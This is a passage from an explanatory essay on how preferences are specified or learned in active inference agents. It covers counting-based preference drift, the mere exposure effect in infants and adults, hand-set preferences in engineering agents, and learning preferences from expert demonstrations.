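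Only the second kind of agent has a fixed taste that it can discover. Giving each agent ten free coffees on the first day would distinguish them. The second agent's later orders would not change, but the first would order much more coffee. The agents that learned to seek holes started with flat preferences, so their taste for holes came from chance outcomes and from acting on the preferences those outcomes produced.

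### Common or good

Economists use similar urn models to describe competition between technologies. In Gottfried and Grosskinsky's example, the more people buy electric cars, the more charging stations there are, which makes the cars more attractive to the next buyer. A worse technology can still win through early luck, but it improves as it becomes popular. In the café example, only the count changes, since the hundredth cup of tea is no better than the first.

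The main objection to learning preferences by counting is that they drift toward whatever is frequent, because the rule receives the same input from a good outcome as from an equally common bad one. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* defines a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". By that definition, an agent that has learned to want bad tea has made no mistake. The definition is consistent, but it leaves no way to say that the agent would be better off with something else.

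The urn would come to favour the better option if balls were added only after good outcomes. Pemantle discusses urns that assign treatments in a clinical trial. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 40%. A doctor draws a ball to choose the next patient's treatment, and adds a ball of the same colour only if the patient recovers. The share of A balls then approaches 100%, and the chance of drawing B roughly halves each time the number of patients grows eightfold. If the doctor added a ball whether or not the patient recovered, either treatment could end up more common.

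Psychologists have a similar idea called the law of effect, in which an animal makes each choice in proportion to the total reward that choice has brought. They have tested models of this kind on pigeons, rats and people, with mixed results. Both the law and the trial depend on a signal of success, which reward-free learning lacks. An animal could get this signal from inherited preferences about its body, for example by counting only the meals that relieved its hunger.

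### Lowering risk by giving in

Counting also gives an agent a second way to reduce risk. Suppose an agent starts with nine counts for feeling warm and one for feeling cold, so C gives warmth a probability of 90%. The agent is in a cold room with a stove. If it leaves the stove unlit, it will certainly feel cold, which has a risk of −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. Lighting the stove would guarantee warmth and reduce the risk to 0.11 nats.

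If the stove doesn't work, the agent feels cold every hour and counts it. After 90 hours, its counts are 9 for warm and 91 for cold. The risk of staying cold has fallen to 0.09 nats, slightly less than the risk of staying warm at the beginning, even though the room is just as cold. If someone then repaired the stove, the agent would have little reason to light it.

The updating rule produces this change without the agent planning it. The adjustment can be useful, since someone who moves to a rainy city may be happier once they get used to the rain. It is dangerous when an outcome is harmful but the agent no longer prefers to avoid it. A person in a freezing house, for example, loses heat even if they have stopped minding the cold. This danger is a good reason to keep C fixed, as is usually done.

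### Outcomes that nobody survives to count

Some outcomes can never enter an agent's tally because they kill it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe path and one that leads over a cliff, with a starting count of 1 for each outcome and g = 1. Its chance of dying on the first choice is 1/2. If it survives, its counts are 2 and 1, so its chance of dying next is 1/3, and then 1/4. The probability of surviving n choices is:

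1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Only one agent in 100 survives 99 choices. By then the survivor strongly prefers the safe path, which has a probability of 99% under C. It avoids the cliff because it has never fallen, not because it has learned that falling is bad, and it would avoid a mango it had never tasted just as strongly.

The agents on the frozen lake can die and start again with their counts intact, but an animal cannot. Counting the deaths of others would not help either, because under this rule a mouse that often saw cats catch mice would come to prefer seeing that happen.

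*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) argues that active inference agents have an advantage in dangerous situations because they can predict a danger and plan around it, whereas reinforcement learning agents without a model of the world have to visit a dangerous state before they can learn to avoid it. But predicting a fall only keeps an agent away from a cliff if its prior preferences, C, already give falling a low probability. The agent can learn where the cliff is from experience, but its dislike of falling must have another source.

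In the survival simulation by Grimbly and colleagues, the researchers supplied the agent's dislikes. For example, their rule for changing preferences heavily penalised food and empty squares once thirst became critical. The agent did learn by counting, but it learned how its bodily signals related to its needs rather than what to dislike. In animals, natural selection could supply the dislikes, because it acts on a whole population and some members survive.

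### What the proposed remedies repair

Defenders of preference learning can answer these objections in several ways. The table shows how each answer would affect the agents in the café and on the cliff path.

| Answer | Early luck | Good versus common | Fatal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agents only by persistence | No effect | Dismisses the question | No effect |
| Explore more | Delays its effect | No effect | More likely |
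| Lower the precision | Removes its effect if g is below 1 | No effect | More likely |
| Forget old counts | Replaces it with recent luck | No effect | No effect |
| Keep part of C fixed | Overcomes it if g is 1 or less | Helps for the outcomes it covers | Much less likely |

By Sajid and colleagues' standard, a hole-seeker that persists is a success. But Miller, Albarracin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Resilience and active inference* that persisting is not enough for resilience, and that a system can be stable without flourishing. Friston is an author of both papers. Counting can also fail by the standard of persistence itself, since 99% of the agents at the cliff die within 99 choices.

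An agent that tries everything might seem less dependent on its first few experiences. Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem, the "bad bootstrap" (a term Tschantz and colleagues have also used), in which an agent's existing beliefs prevent it from gathering the evidence that would correct them. For example, soldiers may take stimulants to stay alert on the battlefield, where this makes sense, and remain addicted after they return home. Miller and colleagues describe such an agent as trapped in a local minimum, a solution better than those close to it but worse than others further away.

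Exploration can correct a false belief because it can produce evidence against it. Someone choosing between two slot machines should occasionally play the one that has paid less so far, since its low payouts may have been bad luck. Pemantle describes a strategy of this kind that, in the long run, earns as much on average as the better machine. This works because each pull gives evidence of how well the machine pays. In the café, each order only adds to a count, so trying coffee ten times makes the agent like coffee more, however it tastes.

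Exploration therefore changes which chance events shape the learned preference. Suppose an agent orders its favourite 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. If its first drink is tea, coffee has only about a one in 19 chance of ever catching up in count. If it instead alternates between the two for its first 20 orders, its counts will be 11 and 11. With g = 1, its long-run share of tea will probably be between 30% and 70%. With g = 2, one drink will still take over, but which one will depend on later chance. An agent on the cliff path can't explore this way, because trying both options is fatal.

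Miller and colleagues suggest making high-level beliefs less precise, so that unlikely alternatives can compete. They think this may explain some effects of psychedelic drugs. In the café, reducing g from 2 to 0.5 would break an agent's habit. With 90 counts for tea and 10 for coffee, it would order tea 75% of the time instead of 99%, and the shares would slowly even out. But this would also happen if the tea were bad and the coffee good.

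Letting old counts fade can help an agent adapt when its surroundings change, but it can also make lock-in worse. Suppose the café agent multiplies its counts by 0.9 before adding each new one, so that they total about 10, and orders with g = 1. Its share of tea is as likely to drift up as down, but each order changes the share noticeably, so it never settles in the middle. Within a few hundred orders, the agent will probably be ordering only one drink. The count for the other drink will have faded almost to zero, so the agent is very unlikely to order it again. An agent that remembered everything could have kept ordering both. Letting the counts fade towards their starting values instead of zero would prevent this lock-in.

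**A fixed part of C.** The last answer is to protect some preferences from counting. A simple way to do this is to multiply each count by a fixed weight, w, which acts like an inherited utility:

P(action i) = (wᵢcᵢ)^g / Σ (wⱼcⱼ)^g

Suppose coffee is better for the agent and has a weight of 2, while tea has a weight of 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results for options of unequal "fitness" apply here. If g is 1, coffee always takes over eventually, even after a long run of teas, and the same would be true with any smaller advantage in weight. If g is above 1, tea can still take over if the agent happens to choose it often enough early on. When g is 2, about 2% of agents will drink tea forever and never try coffee, and others will try coffee but still settle on tea.

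Fixed weights make the largest difference on the cliff path. If falling has a fixed penalty of 10 nats and g is 1, about four agents in 10,000 die within 10,000 choices. Without the penalty, about one in 10,000 survives.

Frequent exposure can eventually override even a strong fixed preference. An agent with a fixed preference of 10 nats for warmth would prefer cold once it had about 22,000 times as many counts for cold as for warmth. If it started with one count for each and added a count for cold every hour, this would take two and a half years. A safer design would learn preferences only over things like drinks and places, not bodily outcomes. Strong protection against drift has a drawback, because an agent learns little about the states it avoids, as Grimbly and colleagues found.

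### Being unsure what one wants

People are often uncertain about their own preferences, and neither a fixed C nor a single tally represents this uncertainty well. One informal proposal is that the uncertainty keeps them from satisfying their goals too easily. A man who wants to see himself as a good cook could eat alone and never hear a complaint. If he also wants his sister to think well of his cooking, he may invite her to dinner and find out that his soup is too salty. In active inference terms, he has more than one C and switches between them when he acts.

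This would limit the kind of giving in that happened in the cold room, but only if the preferences depend on different evidence. Two preferences the man learned from the same solitary dinners would drift together. His sister's opinion helps because it doesn't change when he gets used to his own soup.

Drift does little harm when the alternatives are equally good for the agent. If tea and coffee are equally healthy, it hardly matters that an agent prefers tea because it happened to order tea first. The urn model may even help explain why one person comes to care about stamps and another about football. Two people with the same inherited needs could have slightly different early experiences, act on them, and end up with very different tastes.

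## Do infants and adults come to prefer what is familiar?

The counting rule predicts that a strange sensation can become one that the agent acts to keep. For example, someone who starts wearing a ring may fiddle with it all week, and a year later may notice it only when it is missing. The rule looks defective because it led simulated agents to favour holes and grey walls, but it may describe something real about minds if people also grow fond of whatever they meet often.

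### A fixed part and a learned part

Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, wanted to explain why infants reach for things that touch their skin when nobody rewards them for it. They divide C into two parts. One part is fixed and covers observations that the agent has to maintain to survive, such as its blood sugar. The other, which they call the self-prior, covers sensations that can vary harmlessly, such as the pattern of touch on an arm. The agent learns the self-prior by recording how often each sensation occurs.

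They assume that the two parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(o|C) = P_fixed(o_E) × P_self(o_I)

Here o_E stands for the observations that matter for survival and o_I for the rest. Multiplying their probabilities adds their surprise, so the agent can weigh an unfamiliar touch against low blood sugar. Unlike the agent in the cold room, which could learn to prefer the cold, this agent will never learn to prefer hunger, however long a famine lasts, because hunger does not enter the counts.

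Independence also has the drawback that the agent's liking for the feel of a blanket cannot depend on whether the agent is cold. The agent could still learn that blankets are warm and want one for that reason.

Kim and colleagues left the fixed part out of both simulations to see what the self-prior would do alone, so their results don't show how well the two parts work together.

### A sticker on the arm

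In the simpler simulation, the agent's right hand moves along a line of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Its left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3, with a touch sensor at each. Five hand positions and eight patterns of touch make 40 possible observations. At each step the agent can stay still or move its hand one position left or right, and it plans four steps ahead. It already knows exactly how its world works, so it has nothing to gain from exploring, and any purpose in its behaviour must come from its prior preferences, C.

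C is flat at the start, and the agent ignores a sticker on its arm. Kim and colleagues then let it move at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker. During this time it feels a touch on its arm only where its hand is. When they then put a sticker at position 1 while the hand is at position 4, the agent feels a touch where its hand isn't, which never happened during the random movement. It moves its hand to the sticker. When they move the sticker to position 3, the hand follows.

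The agent can't remove the sticker in this version. Reaching helps because a hand on top of a sticker produces a single touch, just as the hand alone would. The agent is restoring a familiar sensation, though an observer might think it was curious about the sticker.

Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 random steps. Afterwards the agent no longer reached consistently for a sticker there, though it still reached for one at position 1. The table shows how counting could produce this result, assuming that each observation starts with a count of 1 and the hand spends equal time at every position.

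| Observation | Count after 10,000 steps without a sticker | Count after 20,000 more with a sticker at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand at 4, no touch | 2,001 | 2,001 |
| Hand at 4, touch at 3 | 1 | 4,001 |
| Hand at 3, touch at 3 | 2,001 | 6,001 |
| Hand at 4, touch at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand at 1, touch at 1 | 2,001 | 2,001 |

With the counts in the middle column, moving the hand from position 4 to a sticker at position 3 makes the agent's sensations 2,001 times as probable under C, a gain of 7.6 nats. With the counts in the last column, the gain is only 0.4 nats. The agent has also begun to prefer the sticker to bare skin, since a touch at 3 is now twice as familiar as no touch when its hand is at 4. If someone took the sticker away, the agent would have a slight reason to want it back, like the person with the missing ring.

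The other simulation is more realistic. The agent has jointed arms and a grid of 80 by 30 touch sensors on its left forearm, and neural networks learn both the world model and the self-prior. A sticker comes off if the hand stays on it for ten steps in a row. After 2,000 training episodes of 1,000 steps each, the agent reached for a sticker, kept touching it and removed it. Kim and colleagues tested eight trained models in eight settings each, for a total of 64 tests. On average, expected free energy fell when the agent reached the sticker and fell further when the sticker came off. They chose the run that illustrates the reaching because it showed the behaviour clearly, and they do not give a success rate.

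The agent reached for the sticker even when its hand was not touching the arm at the start. Touch alone could not explain this, because a touch at one spot feels the same whether a hand or a sticker causes it. The self-prior must have combined touch with the sense of where the hand was.

Kim and colleagues partly determined what was normal for this agent by choosing how rare stickers would be. The agent wore a sticker in half of its training episodes, but they trained the self-prior on a selection in which only about 5% of episodes had one. The agent might still have reached for the sticker if they had used all of the episodes, because stickers appeared in random places and a touch at any particular spot would still have been rare.

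### Reaching and looking in infants

The simulations resemble a 1986 experiment in which Ann Bigelow placed a silent toy on the bodies of blind infants to study how they reached for it. Chinn, Noonan and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face*, followed infants from just under 2 months to 11 months. About every two weeks, the researchers applied a vibrating target to eight places on the infant's face, including the ears and chin. To reach it, an infant has to combine touch with a sense of where the hand is, as the simulated agent did. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin report that infants who locate a touch better are also better at recognising themselves in a mirror.

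These studies mainly measure how well infants reach for a vibrating target and reveal less about why they reach. A baby might reach because the target is irritating, interesting or different from what the baby usually feels. Only the last explanation requires a self-prior. A better test would be to remove something familiar. If the self-prior explanation is right, a baby who has worn a soft bracelet for a month should try to get it back when it is removed. Leaving the vibrating target in place until the baby stops reaching would not distinguish between the explanations, because irritation and interest also fade.

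Kim and colleagues suggest that the self-prior could explain other findings. Preterm infants who lie inside a nest of soft boundaries make fewer unstable stretching movements and keep their limbs bent. Kim and colleagues propose that these infants are trying to restore the posture and touch they knew in the womb. That is possible, but the boundaries may simply hinder stretching. Kim and colleagues also suggest that infants who open a cupboard for an adult whose hands are full are restoring a scene they have often watched. Distinguishing this from a wish to help would require an equally unusual scene in which nobody was in difficulty.

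Infants also seek out new things. After seeing the same picture many times, they look at it less and turn to a different one, and psychologists routinely use this to find out which pictures infants can tell apart. Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors (2022), in *Preferences need inferences*, review experiments by Celeste Kidd and her colleagues, who calculated how predictable each image or sound was from what that infant had already seen or heard. Infants preferred sequences of medium predictability, whereas an agent guided only by its counts would have preferred the most predictable ones.

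Some researchers treat this curiosity as a foundation for later abilities. According to Bownds (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. They then gave artificial neural networks a similar curiosity and let them choose what to practise from 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues accept that infants have both motives, and leave the question of how curiosity and the self-prior compete to future work.

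### Liking after repetition

Much of the evidence from adults concerns the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something after meeting it repeatedly, without any reward. The psychologist Robert Zajonc made the effect famous in 1968 by showing people invented foreign words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, some only once and others up to 25 times. People judged these items more favourably when they had seen them more often. Their situation was close to that of a counting agent, because nothing good or bad followed any of the items.

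Outside the laboratory, people also tend to like familiar brands. *BRAND* (2024), a database of brand ratings, reports a correlation of 0.73 between familiarity and liking. This is weak evidence that familiarity causes liking, because people also buy the brands they like and so become more familiar with them. Experiments that control exposure give stronger evidence.

One such experiment, reported in *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013), compared faces that people consciously saw with faces that the researchers kept out of their awareness. Ratings of the visible faces rose with the number of exposures, with an effect size of 0.86, which psychologists would call large. For the faces outside awareness, the effect size was only 0.06. This result counts against Zajonc's claim that exposure increases liking whether or not people consciously perceive what they are exposed to. If people do keep something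 like a tally, an image that merely reaches the eye may not add to it.

The effect of familiarity also depends on how much a person already likes something. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell various odours in several sessions. All of the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant, while ratings of the unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. The very pleasant odours may have had little room to improve on the rating scale, but that can't explain why the unpleasant ones did not improve.

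The odour results suggest that dislike can prevent familiarity from having any effect, which is a problem for any model that simply adds a learned preference to a fixed one. In such a model, ten encounters with a bad smell should increase the preference for it by as many nats as ten encounters with a neutral one, so the smell should become less unpleasant even if it remains unpleasant overall. Faces show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, the effect was strongest for neutral expressions (1.37) and about half as large for happy (0.61) and angry (0.65) ones, so people still came to like angry faces more, but by a smaller amount.

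Some findings fit the counting rule well. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to like familiar items more only when they saw them mixed with new ones, and others in which how often an item was shown relative to the rest of its set mattered more than its total number of showings. The rule predicts both results, because a preference under C is an item's share of all the showings. If someone sees four faces ten times each, every face has a share of 25%, the same as after one showing each. Van de Cruys and colleagues instead think that people keep track of how easily they usually process things and value whatever is easier than they expected.

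They also describe evidence that people learn preferences from their own choices. People come to like something more after choosing it, even when an experimenter has secretly arranged the choice. Similarly, the café agent's orders strengthened the preferences that led to them.

### When more exposure stops helping

A counting agent's preference for something it keeps meeting grows more and more slowly but never falls. With a starting count of 1, the first ten exposures add 2.4 nats and the next thirty add another 1.3. Van de Cruys and colleagues report that, in a large meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues (2017), people's liking also rose with repetition, but in most studies it peaked at a medium number of repetitions and then declined, forming an inverted U. Researchers sometimes attribute the decline to boredom.

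The number of presentations at which liking peaks varies. *Headlines win elections* (2023) notes that about ten presentations usually produce a reliable effect, and that with 30 or more the effect can reverse for some kinds of material. Its experiment used 40 because voters see real candidates far more than ten times, although earlier work had found the smallest effects on liking at that number. Exposure to fictitious news media still changed how people voted. Familiarity can therefore influence a decision even after so many presentations that its effect on liking should be weak.

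People may tolerate more repetition in music than in pictures. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect in Music* (2012), 21 people rated melodies they had heard 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. They liked the melodies heard 32 times more than the unheard ones, with no sign of a decline. The other differences between exposure levels were not statistically significant. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) found no mere exposure effect when 24 students saw portraits for half a second at a time. The students preferred the set of easier portraits both before and after the repetitions. Studies this small can easily miss a modest effect or misjudge its size.

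Averages can also hide what happens in individuals. Van de Cruys and colleagues point out that if each person's liking peaks at a different moment, the average curve may have no clear peak. Conversely, the average may follow an inverted U even if no individual's liking did.

People in exposure experiments tend to warm to something at first and tire of it later. Defenders of the counting rule might attribute the boredom to the drive for information in expected free energy rather than to C, because a song that someone knows by heart offers no information. But combining this drive with a preference for familiar outcomes seems to predict the opposite order. The information in a song shrinks towards zero as the listener learns it, while its count keeps growing, so an agent should explore early and settle into familiar habits later, as the agent on the small frozen lake did. If old counts faded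 towards their starting values, the preference for a familiar song would have a limit, and an agent could still choose a new song that offered enough information.

### Valuing progress in prediction

Van de Cruys and colleagues try to explain why liking rises and then falls with repetition. They focus on non-reinforced preferences, which do not come from pairing something with a reward or punishment. In their view, repetition helps the brain build a better model of what it perceives. People enjoy this improvement, which stops once they can predict the thing well. A listener's pleasure in a song would then depend on how quickly prediction errors are shrinking, not on how small they have become.

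The numbers below are invented to show how this differs from counting. They describe someone who hears a fairly complicated song seven times.

| Hearing | Prediction error (nats) | Progress since last hearing | Preference gained by counting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | – | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
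| 7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Progress peaks at the fourth hearing and then almost disappears, while the preference from counting keeps growing. Van de Cruys and colleagues use Paul McReynolds's 1971 theory that people come to expect a certain rate of progress to explain why the seventh hearing might be tedious and not just neutral. A listener used to about 0.5 nats of progress per hearing would enjoy the song from the third hearing to the fifth and then look for something else. They might find the second hearing frustrating, and if progress stayed that low, they might give up on the song, as people do with a text that is too difficult.

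This account fits the finding that infants preferred sequences of medium predictability, because those offer the most to learn. It also fits experiments from the 1970s in which adults chose tasks of medium difficulty even though winning earned them nothing. A 2020 study by Blain and Rutledge supports the account more directly, because it separated reward from learning and linked people's positive feelings to how well they were learning. But Van de Cruys and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is scarce, because researchers cannot observe a person's predictions, which depend on everything that person has experienced.

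Very simple things are a problem for the theory. Someone can learn a plain shape almost completely in one or two viewings, so nearly all of the learning progress should come at the start and liking should soon fall. Yet people's liking for simple material can keep growing for ten viewings or so. People also reread favourite books, and Van de Cruys and colleagues cite research showing that spoilers do little to reduce the pleasure of a story. They reply that some works never become fully predictable. People's everyday expectations about faces stay the same however often they look at one of Picasso's cubist faces, so the painting violates those expectations each time. This reply works less well for a child who demands the same bedtime story every night and already knows it well enough to correct any change in the wording.

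Van de Cruys and colleagues do accept that routine can be comforting. They suggest that returning to familiar habits after a hard day helps the body regulate itself, and observe that an unexpected interruption to a habit can be very upsetting. They add that people do not usually much like the things they find most predictable. Wallpaper and average faces are exceptions, perhaps because people want them as a plain background for more interesting things. A person may therefore object strongly to losing something familiar while taking little pleasure in having it. The person with the ring and the agent with the sticker are both like this; the agent acts only when its sensations differ from the usual ones.

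Most exposure studies ask people how much they like something, but C determines what an agent acts to bring about. Someone might rate a song lower after forty hearings and still play it every morning. Until more studies measure choices as well as ratings, the decline in liking is better evidence about pleasure than about C.

Even with that caution, a pure counting rule is a poor model of human preferences. It correctly predicts that repetition alone can make people like something more, and it is probably right that what matters is how often they meet it compared with its alternatives. But it wrongly predicts that people will come to like bad smells as readily as neutral ones, and it cannot explain why they tire of a song.

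## Where do preferences come from when people build the agent?

An artificial agent's preferences are usually easier to trace than a person's, because an engineer chose them. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest that a living thing's preferences could follow from its need to keep its body in balance, but a warehouse robot has no such need. They say that how to define preferences for artificial agents is still unresolved for many practical uses.

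### Four ways to fill in C

The survey lists four options. The first is to specify the observations that the agent should prefer. An engineer who wants a robot to put a cup on a shelf could photograph the cup on the shelf and use the picture as the goal. Taking the picture is easy, but judging whether the robot's view matches it is hard. If the robot compared images pixel by pixel, an empty shelf in the same light might match the picture better than a shelf with the cup on it in different light.

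The second option is to put the preference on the internal states of the agent's model, which summarise an image in far fewer numbers. The engineer then has to either know what those states mean or use the trained model to find the state that corresponds to the photograph. Researchers have used the trained model this way with both simulated and real robots.

A third approach derives preferences from the reward in a reinforcement learning task. One version uses each outcome's reward as its utility in the softmax. Another treats the reward as an additional observation and makes the highest reward the preferred one. Both work in video games, which come with a score, but elsewhere somebody has to define a reward first.

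Finally, the agent can learn its preferences from an expert's demonstrations or from its own experience. Pepper learns them from its own experience, but its designer gives up control over its goals.

### Choosing the numbers

Torzoni and colleagues set their agents' preferences by hand. For the beam, they divided the strength of the sensor signals into six levels and gave them log preferences of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The softmax turns these into a probability of 63% for the strongest bending and 0.4% for the weakest.

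Their other simulated system is an aluminium frame with two columns and a beam across the top. One of three loads shakes it, and the load changes without warning. The agent can choose among five levels of stiffness for the columns and five for the beam. The engineers wanted little vibration, but they also wanted the agent to use as little stiffness as possible. They wrote the two aims as log preferences, where i is the vibration level and j the stiffness level:

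vibration: −(i − 1)^1.3

stiffness: −(j − 1)^0.6

| Level | Vibration penalty (nats) | Stiffness penalty for each part (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 8.1 | – |

Changing both parts from the softest to the stiffest setting adds a penalty of 4.6 nats. The change is worth making if it lowers the vibration from level 6 to level 3, which reduces the vibration penalty by 5.6 nats, but not if it lowers the vibration only to level 4, which reduces that penalty by 3.9 nats. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.3, the agent would stiffen the frame in both cases. The physics of the frame does not determine the choice of 1.3. Torzoni and colleagues describe these preferences as abstract metrics that steer the agent towards the mechanical objective.

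The engineers fixed the agent's aims, and the agent learned for itself how to achieve them. It started without knowing how stiffness affects vibration, and discovered that it should stiffen the columns against a sideways load and the beam against a vertical one.

Even so, the engineers did not fully determine what the agent prefers under C. The agent sorts its sensor signals into clusters and measures the strength of each signal against the usual range for its cluster. Level 1 under a heavy load could therefore involve more shaking than level 4 under a light one. If the agent assigns a signal to the wrong cluster, it may accept more shaking than the engineers intended.

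### One goal or a series of goals

The shape of C matters as well as its content. Torresan and colleagues compared four versions of C on their nine-square grid. A "hard" goal puts nearly all the probability on one square. A "soft" goal spreads it out, giving more to squares closer to the target. They tested each type both with a separate target for every step, which they call goal shaping, and with only the final corner as the target.

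They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. An agent makes four moves per episode and considers all 256 possible sequences, six of which reach the corner. It knows which square it is on but has to learn what its moves do.

| Version of C | Agents that reached the corner |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten in every episode from the eighth |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Most, but with occasional failures throughout |
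| Hard, final corner only | At least 60% in most episodes, after a sharp dip near episode 50 |
| Soft, final corner only | Similar, with a deeper dip |

However, the agents with hard intermediate goals settled on one route and learned less about what their moves would do elsewhere. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents given only the final corner as a goal might cope better if something blocked a path. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

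The best version also required the most from the designer, who had to already know a route to write down a target for every step. That is easy on nine squares, but in a larger task it could amount to solving the problem for the agent.

### Why an unfamiliar plan can look good

The dip near episode 50 happened because agents with only a final goal had learned so little about where some failing plans led that they began to rate those plans above successful ones.

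Suppose C gives the far corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The agent knows a route that reaches the corner on the fourth move. On each of the first three moves, it expects to be on one of the other squares, which adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, of risk. The last move adds only 0.08 nats, so the total is 13.9 nats.

Now take a plan that the agent has almost never tried. At each step it thinks it could be on any of the nine squares with equal probability. The risk per step is:

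(1/9) ln [(1/9) / 0.92] + (8/9) ln [(1/9) / 0.01] = 1.9 nats

Over four steps this comes to 7.6 nats, little more than half the risk of the route that works. The total is this low because the formula for risk subtracts an amount for the spread of predicted outcomes. It subtracts the same amount whether the plan really does lead to different places or the agent has no idea where it leads.

Intermediate goals remove the problem in this example. If C gives the right square a probability of 0.92 at every step, the working route has a total risk of 0.3 nats, while the unfamiliar plan still has 7.6.

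Two other parts of the method kept the agents in the experiment from failing completely. First, the agents also score each plan by its variational free energy, which is high when the agent is unsure where the plan leads. Second, they add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same move and make the move with the highest total, instead of following the best plan. The six successful plans all begin with a move right or down, so their combined probability could be higher than that of a single bad plan.

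Torresan and colleagues point out that the effect also encourages exploration. Once an agent has tried the unfamiliar plan, it knows where the plan leads, and the plan loses its advantage. They also recommend soft goals to limit the problem, but their evidence is thin. Agents with soft goals had the deeper dip and spent 15% of their time at the final corner, compared with 14.2% for agents with hard goals. An attractive but mistaken plan wastes one episode on a grid without hazards, but a robot at the top of a staircase could fall while finding out where an unfamiliar plan leads.

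### Is this just reward design?

Torresan and colleagues argue that specifying C "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Active inference is often presented as an alternative to reward, but they argue that the difference is smaller than it sounds for someone building an agent.

Preferences in active inference closely parallel rewards in reinforcement learning. A hard goal is like a sparse reward, which an agent receives only when it succeeds, and a soft goal is like a dense one, which it also receives as it gets closer. Intermediate goals correspond to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress. Many of the larger active inference systems reuse the reward that came with a reinforcement learning task. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, describe setting the prior preference and designing a reward as the same question.

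The two kinds of agent pursue their goals differently, but that doesn't affect where the goals came from. Mazzaglia and colleagues are right that a reward usually belongs to the environment and a preference to the agent, but in an artificial system an engineer normally writes both. A designer could instead let simulated evolution find the reward, but would then have to choose the measure of fitness.

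Designers can therefore make the same mistakes when they specify C as when they design rewards. The beam agent prefers strong sensor signals, and in the simulation it can produce them only by moving the mass. An agent that could also shake its own sensors might satisfy the same preference without bending the beam.

### Learning C from an expert

Good behaviour is sometimes easier to demonstrate than to describe. MountainCar, a standard test for learning algorithms, is an example. A car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The obvious choice of C, a normal distribution centred on the flag, penalises the car for backing away from the flag.

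Shin and colleagues call such a C a global preference, because it stays the same wherever the agent is. They replace it with a local one, which depends on what the agent observes now:

P(next observation | current observation)

To estimate it, they took 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert's runs and trained a neural network to predict the second observation in each pair from the first. They used the network's prediction as C. If there were only a few possible observations, the result would be close to a tally. Suppose the expert's car was at the bottom of the valley 100 times and went left 80 times. From that position, C would give a probability of 80% to being further left and 20% to being further right, an advantage of 1.39 nats for going left.

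This C follows frequency, as it did for the agents that came to prefer holes, but here someone chose the behaviour that was counted because it was good. The agent's own actions are not counted, so its early luck cannot become a lasting preference, as it did in the café.

At each step, the agent receives a score equal to the log probability of its new observation under C, plus a term for information. It learns which actions lead to the highest total score, as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does with reward. Shin and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), and averaged the results over 50 runs.

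In MountainCar, agents with the global preference learned very little, while those with the learned C succeeded. In CartPole, the global preference worked but was slower. The researchers did not try a global preference in Acrobot because it was unclear what that preference should be, which is an argument for using demonstrations. The information term made little difference in any of the tasks.

Copying the expert's actions, known as behavioural cloning, did about as well as learning C in MountainCar and better in CartPole. The learned C beat an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations, but that method had to divide the agent's continuous observations into coarse categories. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that learning was sometimes unstable. Their results are good evidence against using a fixed preference for the final goal, but weaker evidence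 for learning C instead of copying actions.

The experts in these experiments were programs, taken from a public collection, that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. The preferences therefore came from the programs' behaviour, which came from rewards that the task designers had written.

### When the expert is wrong

A tally of expert behaviour includes the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert driver takes the correct turn 95 times out of 100. The learned C then favours the correct turn by ln 19, or about 2.9 nats. An agent that always chooses the better-scoring option will take the correct turn every time, making it more reliable than the expert, while an agent that matches C exactly will miss the turn 5% of the time.

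Neither agent can correct a mistake that the expert makes regularly. If the driver missed the turn 95 times out of 100, both agents would learn to prefer missing it. They would also pick up the driver's harmless habits, such as slowing down outside a particular bakery, because the tally does not record why the driver did anything.

Expert demonstrations also leave gaps. A driver who never skids provides no examples of how to recover from a skid, and imitators tend to get into situations that their teachers avoided. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of straying from what the expert demonstrated, it has a 63% chance of straying within 100 steps. Once it has strayed, it is more likely to make another mistake and stray further. Researchers call these cascading errors. An agent that learns C from demonstrations could still try to return to familiar situations, but its C would be guesswork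 until it got there.

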